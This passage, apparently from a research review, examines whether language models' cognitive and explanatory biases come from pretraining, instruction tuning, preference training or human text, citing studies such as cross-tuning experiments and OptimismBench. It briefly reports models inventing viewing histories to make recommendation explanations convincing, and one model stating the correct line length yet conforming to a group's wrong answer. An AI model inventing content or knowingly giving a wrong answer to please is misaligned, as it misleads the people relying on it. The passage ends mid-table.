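Comparisons between pretrained models and their chat versions can also be misleading when many answers are unreadable, because the readable ones may differ from the rest. *OptimismBench* compares the two, and the researchers could read only 11% of the answers from one pretrained Mistral model, compared with 100% from its chat version. For two of the pretrained Llama models, they could read about 60%.

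Another approach is to put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the pretrained model the form of an answer. When Itzhak and colleagues did this, most pretrained models' bias scores stayed low. But pretrained Mistral's score for one bias, the certainty effect, rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. In that case, tuning may have revealed a tendency the pretrained model already had.

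### Stronger biases after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues tested three biases in 2023:

- **The decoy effect.** Adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose the product that it resembles but that beats it on every count.
- **The certainty effect.** People prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.
- **Belief bias.** People judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion that does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds.

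Belief bias is the closest of the three to an explanatory bias, since it involves accepting a bad inference because its conclusion is believable. The researchers measured it with two scores. The first is a model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions minus its accuracy on valid arguments about made-up things. The second is its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions minus its accuracy on invalid arguments about made-up things. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as people's.

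| Pretrained and tuned model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003) | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose, though the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Results for the decoy effect were mixed. Flan-T5, for example, chose the more expensive of two products nearly every time even without a decoy, so a decoy favouring that product could not increase its share.

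Belief bias may have increased partly because the models became better at judging the arguments. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, the more accurate ones also had higher bias scores. An argument's content can bias a model's answers only if the model can interpret it, and a model that always answers "valid" shows no belief bias. GPT-4 was more accurate than all of these models, at 84%, but less biased than the two GPT-3.5 versions. Belief bias might therefore rise as a model starts to interpret the arguments and fall once it can reason about them well. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this against the pretrained GPT-4, because the company did not release it.

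### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) returned to the question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. With instruction tuning, the score for belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo.

OLMo's other belief score, for invalid arguments, rose from 0.00 to 0.53. Together, these scores mean that the tuned OLMo answered "invalid" more often about real things than about made-up ones, both when the argument was valid and believable and when it was invalid and unbelievable. A general lean towards "invalid" for real-world content would explain both scores, whereas belief bias would explain only one. The tuned T5 showed the human pattern on both scores.

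The two models differed in their instruction data as well as their pretraining, so either could have caused the contrast. To separate these causes, the researchers used cross-tuning, in which each model also trains on the other's instruction data. T5's usual data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks with single answers, while OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. If the instruction data determines a bias, OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan. If the pretrained model determines it, OLMo should show a similar bias whether tuned on Flan or Tulu-2.

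They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. The table shows the average over the three runs for belief bias and for the three biases on the list most closely related to explanation.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
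| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Explaining others' actions by character instead of circumstances | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Overestimating one's influence on outcomes | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Belief bias depends mostly on the pretrained model. It was negative in all six runs with OLMo and positive in all six with T5, and changing the instruction data hardly affected the averages.

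To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They grouped the points first by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For two groups, each model's score is

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. The average over all the models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

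Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and grouping at random gave 0.014. Only the first was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used the scores on thousands of separate scenarios instead of one average per bias, grouping by pretrained model (0.066) and grouping by instruction data (0.034) were both better than chance.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their results show that it matters more than the instruction data, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, meaning that a typical model was only about 10% closer to models with the same pretraining than to the others. Much of the remaining variation came from chance. For example, OLMo's scores for status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs that differed only in the random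 seed. Anyone who tunes a model once and compares it with the original could easily mistake such noise for an effect of tuning.

The experiment may also have used too little tuning to affect the biases much. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. T5 tuned this way scored an average of 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the official Flan-T5. The bias had the same direction but was much smaller, so the amount or type of tuning evidently affects the size of a bias. A check on six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral partly answers this objection, because they also grouped by pretrained model.

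Before tuning, both models' belief scores were close to zero. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a latent bias which tuning brings out, but the same results would appear if pretraining left no bias and only determined how a model responds to tuning. "Pretraining" here also covers every difference between the two pretrained models, including their size, design and training text.

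### How far the result applies to explanations

Most of the 32 biases concern decisions, especially those of managers and investors. Examples include selling shares too early after they rise and overvaluing one's own property. The tests don't cover accepting a false purpose, choosing between one disease and two, or judging a pill from patient records. Applying the result to explanatory biases is therefore an extrapolation.

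The three rows of the table closest to explanation give it little support. None of the 12 models had much tendency to explain people's actions by character, so there was hardly any bias to trace. Another row measures overestimating one's influence, which resembles the illusion of causality. Switching the instruction data from Tulu-2 to Flan raised the average there by 0.13 in both models, and switching the pretrained model from T5 to OLMo raised it by 0.11. By these averages, the instruction data mattered about as much as the pretrained model, but the three runs of T5 on Flan ranged from −0.03 to 0.40, too much variation for a firm conclusion either way.

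*OptimismBench* suggests that later training can have larger effects when developers apply all of it. It compares eleven pretrained models with their chat versions, which in most cases had gone through preference training as well as instruction tuning. Each model estimated the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The measure is

skew = estimate of success + estimate of failure − 100,

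with both estimates in percent. In all five Qwen pairs the chat version had a lower skew than the pretrained one, by 6 to 16 points. In all four Llama pairs it had a higher skew, by 15 to 41 points. Later training almost eliminated the skew in one Qwen model, from 16.1 to −0.1, but pushed a smaller one further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it turned −6.4 into 18.7.

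The benchmark's skew formula detects a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions. The benchmark treats a positive skew as optimism, but a model that puts both success and failure at 60% has a skew of 20 and is no more optimistic than pessimistic. The tendency to overrate whatever a question mentions may matter more for explanations than optimism does, since a model that has it would probably overrate a suggested cause too.

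*OptimismBench* attributes the direction of the shift to each company's training methods. But the Qwen and Llama models also differ in their pretraining, and nobody swapped the later training between them. Given the cross-tuning results, Llama's later training might not have had the same effect on a Qwen model.

### Learning what raters like

Preference training is a second way for human taste to influence a model. Developers typically convert human raters' choices into a numerical reward and train the model to increase that reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

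Suppose raters compare a tidy but less probable explanation with an untidy but more probable one, and pick the tidy one 60% of the time. In the standard theory of this method, the best-trained model has

odds of giving the tidy explanation = original odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The raters' odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If the model originally gave each explanation half the time, its original odds were 1. With a β of 1, it would end up giving the tidy explanation 60% of the time, just as the raters chose it. With a β of 0.1, the odds would be 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so it would give the tidy explanation 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become an almost fixed habit in the model, although real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum exactly.

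The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists biased raters as one of three root causes of cognitive biases in models. For explanations, the evidence is mostly about what raters like rather than what models learn from them. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and 14 models rate explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. Both groups tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a rank correlation between word count and rating of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Explanations that were harder to read also scored higher.

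The correlation with length may partly reflect content. The shortest explanations, which both groups rated lowest, averaged about 28 words, usually in a single sentence, and gave only the link that the recommendation system had found. People may have wanted more information rather than more words, and preferring a fuller explanation of a film recommendation is not a bias.

More worryingly, people gave the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations written by a language model that had no information about the viewer's history or how the system worked. The model made up viewing histories and tastes instead. The bare explanations, which gave the real link, averaged 3.12. Wardatzky and colleagues found that neither people nor models reliably noticed false content. Raters who can't check an explanation must judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds, so preference training based on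 their ratings would reward convincing inventions. Using models as raters instead would not solve this, because they rated the uninformed explanations almost as highly, at 3.55.

Few studies directly compare models before and after preference training. In the 2023 study, Itzhak and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, only the later of which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The certainty effect rose from 0.24 to 0.67, and belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.55 to 0.65, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions. *OptimismBench* cites work by Jixuan Leng and colleagues that links this kind of training to overconfident answers. No published study appears to have measured whether preference training makes models favour simpler explanations or causal wording.

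Training can also aim to remove a bias. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning in which following a biasing cue, such as a statement that most people chose a certain answer, does not help the model earn a reward. The paper argues that training only on unbiased answers tends to teach surface patterns that fail on new kinds of bias. A version for explanations could use disease problems in which a single disease is the right answer exactly half the time, so that a model could earn a high reward only by using the probabilities. Developers would first need to check that raters had not already rewarded the bias on open questions, which have no correct answer to check the raters' preferences against.

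### When writing out the reasoning makes things worse

Chain-of-thought mainly helped the weaker models in the collider experiments. Elsewhere it can do harm. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and tested whether models also do worse with chain-of-thought. They found clear harm in three:

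- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and decides whether a new string fits. Chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose accuracy did not fall.
- **Face recognition.** The model sees a face and then picks out the same person from a set of similar faces. Accuracy fell in all six of the models that could process images.
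- **Categories with exceptions.** The model learns labels that mostly follow a simple rule. Chain-of-thought slowed every model down, and in the worst case the model needed 331% more rounds of practice, more than four times as many.

The last task, which bears directly on explanatory bias, comes from research by Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo. They found that asking people to explain what they observe helps them discover broad, simple patterns, but makes them learn more slowly and make more mistakes when the pattern has exceptions. Someone who notices that nearly all the red lorries go to the northern depot may keep looking for a rule that covers the exception, when remembering it would be quicker. If chain-of-thought has this effect on models, it could strengthen a preference for simple explanations. The models' slower learning fits that account but does not prove it, because reasoning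 might have slowed them for some other reason.

Results were mixed on the other three tasks. When people explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true, they become less likely to notice the inconsistency. Chain-of-thought generally helped models with this task, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models can draw on formal logic that most participants never learned. On a task about tilting glasses of water, chain-of-thought made little difference. On the third task, which involved weighing many features of several options, chain-of-thought improved performance, perhaps because the whole list stays in the model's context while a person has to remember it.

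These results suggest that chain-of-thought should reduce an explanatory bias when the error comes from skipping a calculation, such as multiplying the probabilities of two diseases or counting the patients who recovered. It is less likely to help when the model has nothing to calculate and can only look for a pattern or a reason.

### Models trained to reason

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether training models to reason makes them less biased. He gave seven models from four companies 30 decision problems, five for each of six biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. He compared each reasoning model with a similar model that answered directly or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model with reasoning turned off.

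Each problem's score runs from −1 to 1, and its absolute value measures how far an irrelevant detail moved the answer. On average, this value was 0.031 higher for the reasoning models (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), a difference that could easily be chance. It was typically about 0.25 for the models that answered directly, so even the most favourable end of the interval, a reduction of 0.010, would be only a slight improvement.

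More reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases either. Kraishan requested reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but not all the models adjusted how much they reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620 tokens as the limit rose, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

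Only anchoring went in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing was reliably reversed, at −0.336, and the averages for loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalating commitment to a failing project were negative in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed models past neutrality into the opposite bias, but he did not test any model both before and after that training. The reversals conflict with earlier results from the same benchmark, including the positive framing scores of the official tuned versions of OLMo and T5. The direction of the scores depends on handling reversed answer scales correctly, so the reversals need an independent check.

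Two other studies also found that extra reasoning does not always help. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which covers questions about what other people believe or intend, longer reasoning was associated with more failures, though harder questions could cause both.

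That study also found that models often started from the answer options and worked backwards to justify one of them. Making the model reach its own answer before it saw the options reduced the problem. In a test of explanatory bias that offers two explanations, a model can likewise work backwards from the more satisfying one and write a sound-looking argument for it. Its written reasoning would then reflect the bias instead of correcting it. Asking for the probabilities before showing the explanations would make that harder.

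## Whether the biases come from human text

Cross-tuning suggests that pretraining matters more than instruction data, but pretraining combines a learning method with an enormous amount of text. A common view is that the text is to blame: people wrote it, people have explanatory biases, and so models picked up the biases from people. Spelled out for any one bias, this inheritance argument has four premises:

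1. Human text carries the bias.
2. Training a model to predict text rewards it for reproducing the bias.
3. Models show the bias in its human form.
4. No other account explains this as well.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because the best available explanation is sometimes wrong. The premises may also hold for one bias and fail for another, so a good case that models inherited a belief in false purposes would not show that they inherited a preference for single causes.

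### What people don't write down

People rarely write down what everyone knows, so what they write can differ from what they would say if a psychologist asked them in an experiment. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes the resulting gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world, which Gordon and Van Durme named reporting bias. For example, a novelist mentions the switch that turned on a light, but not the bulb or the power supply. A model trained on millions of such sentences could learn that one cause is usually enough, and so acquire a bias from human text that the writers themselves did not hold.

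Omissions of this kind seem to affect models that learn from captioned images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) used linguistics and psychology to predict what people would leave out of captions, and confirmed that public collections lacked it. Models trained on those collections did poorly at the kinds of reasoning that involve this information. Giving caption writers different instructions looked like a promising way to get the missing information, which suggests that the writers had noticed it but hadn't thought it worth mentioning.

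Text may also lack biases that people have. Kelemen and Rosset's students accepted more false purpose-based explanations when hurried, but most writers can take their time, and some have editors. Weak explaining away might leave even less trace in text. If it happens because people imagine too few possible states of the world, as Davis and Rehder propose, then only the resulting conclusions could appear in what they write.

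The people who wrote the text that models learn from are not a representative sample of people. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which used a model trained on text from before about 1930, warns that the surviving record over-represents literate people with institutional connections. It treats the model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, rather than of what they believed. Today's web has more writers, but some people still write far more than others.

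Researchers could check whether human text carries a given explanatory bias by counting examples of it. Joshi and colleagues did this for word order, counting how often writers mention a cause before its effect. To study explanations by purpose, researchers could sample sentences that explain natural things and count how many give a purpose that played no part in producing the thing. They would also have to count sentences that correct such explanations, since the same body of text includes biology textbooks. Without such counts, the claim that text carries the bias is a reasonable guess.

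### What prediction rewards

The best evidence that training on text shapes answers to unrelated tasks comes from *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024). (Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it.) They argue that a system's weaknesses make sense once we know what problem it developed to solve, much as human back pain makes sense once we know that our ancestors walked on four legs.

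One task used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whether or not the hidden message is a probable sentence, but a 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. It also reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% when it was not.

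Bayes' rule explains why, because the probability of a decoding depends on both how common it is and how well it fits the coded letters. One message read "their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Suppose the model judged the coded letters to be nine times as likely if the word was "chanted", but "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 9, or more than five to one, in favour of the wrong word. Common text has its greatest influence when the model is unsure of the decoding. A perfect decoder would have ruled out "changed" from the letters alone, however common the word was.

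Training a model to reason reduces this influence but does not remove it. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), OpenAI's o1 still had an accuracy on the cipher that ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

An explanation that is common in writing should have the same advantage as a common sentence, whether or not it is biased. If most writing about colds mentions that they clear up by themselves, a model would be less likely to credit the pill. McCoy and colleagues' results therefore support the second premise only for biases that satisfy the first. Their tasks also did not include judging explanations.

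Training a model to predict text also rewards it for matching the particular writer. To continue a post on a homeopathy forum, it has to credit the pill for a recovery, and to continue a statistics textbook, it has to compare recovery rates with and without the pill. A model that predicts both well can give either kind of answer, depending on the prompt and on later training.

### Resnik's argument

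Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that no large language model can avoid harmful social biases. A language model's whole purpose is to approximate the probabilities of human text. A very good approximation will almost certainly capture some of what goes on in people's minds as they write, including their prejudices, and the model has no way to separate those from the rest.

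Resnik's example is the word "nurse". Statistically, at least in the United States, nurses work in healthcare, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning, while the other two are facts about present-day society. It is acceptable to guess that someone in blue hospital clothes is a nurse, but not that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three facts appear in text as patterns of words that occur together, and these patterns don't show which inferences people consider unacceptable. Resnik thinks that training on human feedback can reduce the problem only so far, because the underlying associations remain.

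This argument only partly applies to explanatory biases. The fact about dresses is true, and the guess is wrong because of a social norm that word frequencies don't reveal. Choosing one rare disease over a more probable pair is wrong because of arithmetic, and text contains plenty of correct arithmetic. A model has to learn some of it to predict worked examples in textbooks, so its training gives it a way to correct the error. The argument fits false purposes better, since "trees produce oxygen" and "animals need oxygen to breathe" are both true and often occur together, although a model can also read that photosynthesis came before animals.

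### Errors that models avoided

Models could pick up a bias from human text without repeating what a typical person would say. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested whether models repeat typical human answers to syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. They used four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, all without instruction tuning or preference training, so human raters could not have influenced the results. The models reasoned step by step and chose among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 139 people who had answered the same types of problem.

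On the 27 types with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about three quarters of the time. Every type that was hard for the models was also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually got wrong. A model that copied the typical person's answers would have got those wrong too.

The models did share some errors with people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because some artists may be chemists without being bakers. The valid conclusion is that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3% of the time. PaLM 2 was unusually confident in its errors on the three syllogisms that people most consistently got wrong. All four models were also influenced by the order in which the premises named things,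 which is logically irrelevant. The effect was in the same direction as in people and somewhat larger.

The comparison makes the models look more accurate than they are, because it leaves out the 37 syllogism types for which the right answer is "nothing follows". PaLM 2 almost never chose that answer, partly because the prompt for step-by-step reasoning made it less likely to. If the best model failed on all 37, its accuracy across all 64 types would be about 32%.

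These results show that models do not reproduce the average participant's answers, but models could still have learned both their mistakes and their better answers from human text. That text includes logic textbooks, and people writing at leisure reason better than volunteers hurrying through 64 puzzles.

### How closely the biases match

The third premise is that models show the bias in its human form. "Reproducing a bias" can mean four things, and the results so far support them to different degrees:

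- **Same direction.** Most models, like adults, do worse when a machine needs several causes together than when one is enough.
- **Same amount.** Most models explain away one cause of a shared effect much more strongly than people do.
- **Same items.** Models rated a causal link highest in a chain, as people did, but they also rated it higher under a common cause than alone, which people did not.
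- **Learned from people.** This is the conclusion of the inheritance argument, so it can't also serve as evidence for it.

If a model's bias runs in the same direction as people's, that is only weak evidence that it came from human text. A bias can usually go only one of two ways, so an unrelated error would often match by chance. A match in size across many items would be much harder to explain as coincidence. Even that match might not hold up under rewording. Schröder and colleagues found near-perfect agreement between models and people on moral scenarios, but it broke down when they changed a few words. They recommend checking models against people again for every new research question.

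Models also lack some human biases, which is a problem for the argument that their biases come from human text. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the text passed on the preference for single causes but not weak explaining away. One possible answer is that people write down their beliefs about causes but not the faulty reasoning they use to weigh those causes. That may be true, but if defenders can attribute any bias to the text and any missing bias to an omission from it, their explanation fits every result. It becomes testable only if someone first measures what the text contains and then predicts which biases a model will have.

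### Learning from the same world

One rival account is that people and models make similar errors because they have adapted to the same regularities. If most pairs of symptoms come from a single disease, any good learner will expect one disease, whether it learns from patients or from text. On this account, text matters only as a source of facts about the world.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested a similar idea with a small network trained only on arithmetic. Its training data was a million calculations of the kind needed to value a gamble, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They then fed it gambles that people had chosen between, and used its internal activity to predict the choices. On a large collection of gambles, the predictions accounted for 70.8% of the variation in what people chose, compared with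 21.0% for the same network without training. A model can evidently develop internal activity that tracks human decisions without being trained on human prose.

The researchers fitted the predictions to human choices, so the result shows that the network's activity contains useful information about those choices, but not that the network itself would choose as people do. The training data also partly reflected human language, because Zhu and colleagues made the sums realistic by matching the frequencies of probabilities to those of English phrases that describe them. This mattered little, since evenly spread numbers did almost as well, at 69.3%. But the study concerns gambles and delayed payments, not explanations. To study explanations in a similar way, researchers might train a model on records from a simulated hospital, with no explanations in them, and test whether it favoured single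 diseases more than the records justified.

### Copying published experiments

Contamination is another possible explanation, since models may have learned the biases from psychology papers about them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires. The models could accurately recall items, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

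*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges which line matches another in length after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors in about a third of their answers. Bose gave a text version to three models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described the task as a routine group task, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt described it as a replication of the Asch experiment. In some of these answers, the model stated the right length and then went along with the group.

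The two Llama models in the study hardly ever conformed under either prompt, so this does not hold for all models. Bose also points out that the name of the experiment may have worked as an instruction to conform. Other biases followed different patterns. Anchoring, for instance, did not depend on whether the prompt named it.

Most experiments on explanatory bias do not name the bias in the prompt, but other details can identify the experiment. The word "blicket" hardly occurs outside research on causal learning, so it may lead a model to reproduce typical adult answers. Samiei and colleagues called the objects "nexioms" instead, and all six models they tested still did worse under the conjunctive rule. This is evidence against the word triggering the copying, though the description of the machine could also trigger it.

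A model trained only on text older than the research on these biases could not have copied its answers from that research. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text stops in 1913, decades before Asch, Wason or Kelemen published their research. Its developers also took the answers for instruction tuning from historical documents, not from a modern chatbot. If TypewriterLM accepted that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them, it could not have learned this from a psychology paper about children. The test questions would need wording that a reader in 1913 would understand, because otherwise poor answers might only reflect unfamiliar language.

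The Talkie models would allow a closer comparison. *Time Machine Experiments* mentions that their developers released one model trained on historical text and another, with the same design and training budget, trained on the modern web. Giving both models the same items would show whether a bias depends on anything written after the historical text. But much besides psychology papers has been written since then, so a difference between the models would not by itself show that the papers caused it.

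### "Mimicry Without Understanding"

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B would copy a bias even from a text that calls it a bias. Their four studies also tested other kinds of copying. They put descriptions of human behaviour in the prompt and then asked for the model's own choices, with 100 separate conversations for each model in each condition.

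**Copying a preference.** The first study described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the prompt gave four examples of people preferring Tenits, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the fixed sum was also 10, making the two options equal in value, the model followed the human preference in 37.5% of conversations, taking the sum only when it was in the favoured currency. When the sum was 5, half the value of the lottery, the model did so in 17% of conversations.

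**Copying a choice that reveals no preference.** The second study reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. If the currencies are equal, anyone would choose the larger amount, so the choice doesn't show which currency people like. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for Tenits every time. Yechiam and Tarabeih call the inference illogical. But the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently" and introduced the examples with "specifically". A reader could sensibly conclude that the examples illustrated a preference for Tenits, so the models may have been following the hint.

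**Copying a small sample.** The remaining studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The measure is λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs them equally. Suppose that someone offered a coin toss to win $6 will risk losing $4 but not $5. The researchers average the two ratios:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

In the third study, the prompt described an invented experiment whose participants were either loss averse or the reverse. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the participants were loss averse and about 0.93 when they were the reverse. GPT-4o's values were about 1.24 and 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference.

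**Copying a labelled bias.** The fourth study used the abstracts of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, one of them co-written by Yechiam. All three called loss aversion a bias, but the models still copied it. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.04 after the abstract that reported the weakest human loss aversion (λ = 1.07), and 1.79 after the one that reported the strongest (λ = 1.96). Qwen's λ changed in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ ranged from 1.08 to 1.52.

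The fourth study is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were told to answer using "only" the information in the prompt. A model that behaved like the people in the abstract may have been following that instruction. The study also didn't test a version of the abstract that left out the description of loss aversion as a bias, so it can't show whether that label reduced the copying.

All four studies changed the prompt, not the model's training. They show that a model will often act on a description of human behaviour in its prompt, but not that it acquired its usual habits from such descriptions during training. GPT-4o had little loss aversion when the prompt contained no abstract. For explanatory biases, a researcher could describe Lombrozo's disease experiment in the prompt, with or without a statement that the students were wrong, and then give the model a new disease problem.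 Comparing its answers would show whether the statement helped.

### Weighing information badly

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that the idea that models copy biases from human text does not predict which biases will appear, or explain why they persist across models and why some models have biases that people lack. They propose instead that models process information accurately but fail to account for where it came from and whether it is trustworthy. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler calls the same failing in people metacognitive myopia.

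In their account, Scholten and colleagues list five symptoms in models: absorbing invalid information, giving too much weight to repeated information, neglecting base rates (how common things are to begin with), deciding by frequency, and drawing wrong conclusions from grouped data, as in Simpson's paradox. They describe the first three as well documented and the last two as predictions that still need testing.

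Suppose that 50 websites reprint one woman's story of how a pill cured her cold. A careful reader counts it as one case, but a myopic reader counts it as 50. The myopic reader's belief that the pill works would then come from human text, even though the woman may have been the only person who held it. This account is therefore an alternative to the claim that models copy common human errors, but it is consistent with the claim that the biases start in the text. Scholten and colleagues trace the biases to the samples of information that models receive.

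Researchers could test the two accounts with repeated testimonials. One prompt would contain ten testimonials from different people, and another would contain a single testimonial ten times, clearly marked as reprints. A myopic model would give both sets equal weight. People would have to answer the same questions, because Fiedler developed the idea of myopia to explain human errors, and a shared weakness would not distinguish models from people.

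### Why cross-tuning can't decide

Itzhak and colleagues found that models' biases were more similar when the models shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. This suggests that the biases come from pretraining, but not necessarily from the text, because the two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture and training task. OLMo learned to predict the next word, and T5 learned to fill in missing words. Any of these differences could explain the result.

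People wrote most of the text that both models were trained on, so human authorship can't explain why the models differ in belief bias. The difference might instead reflect differences in the human text they were trained on. To find out whether human text causes a bias, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the training text.

### Removing the examples and retraining

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete every direct example of a pattern from the training text, train a new model on what is left, and test whether it shows the pattern anyway. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) used this method in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* to study a word-order bias. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". When people learn an invented language from phrases with one modifier each, such as "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs",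 and then combine the modifiers, they tend to put the one closer in meaning to the noun next to it, even if their native language uses a different order.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers took text from Wikipedia and found every noun phrase that combined two or more kinds of modifier: words like "these", numbers and adjectives. They replaced each sentence with versions that kept only one modifier per noun, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs".
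2. They trained models of three sizes, from 52 million to 350 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens of the edited text. They trained each size five times with different random seeds.
3. They gave the models 150 pairs of phrases that differed only in the order of the modifiers, and calculated

preference = log P(usual order | preceding text) − log P(reversed order | preceding text).

A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the usual order. The three model sizes did so in 76%, 73% and 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they had learned a human-like preference without any direct examples of it.

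The models' preference only partly matched people's. It was strongest with phrases like "these two dogs", whereas people's is strongest with phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The researchers also tested whether the models simply put the word that most often accompanies a noun closest to it. That rule matched the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time.

The edited text still contained indirect evidence. For example, numbers sometimes followed their nouns, as in "step 5", but words like "these" never did. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that the preference can emerge without strong innate constraints, but they don't identify its source. They also didn't compare the models with others trained on the unedited text, so nobody knows how much stronger the preference would have been with the examples left in.

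For an explanatory bias, a researcher would train several copies of one model on different versions of the same text. Here is a possible design for false purposes:

| What the researcher removes | What a weaker bias would suggest |
|---|---|
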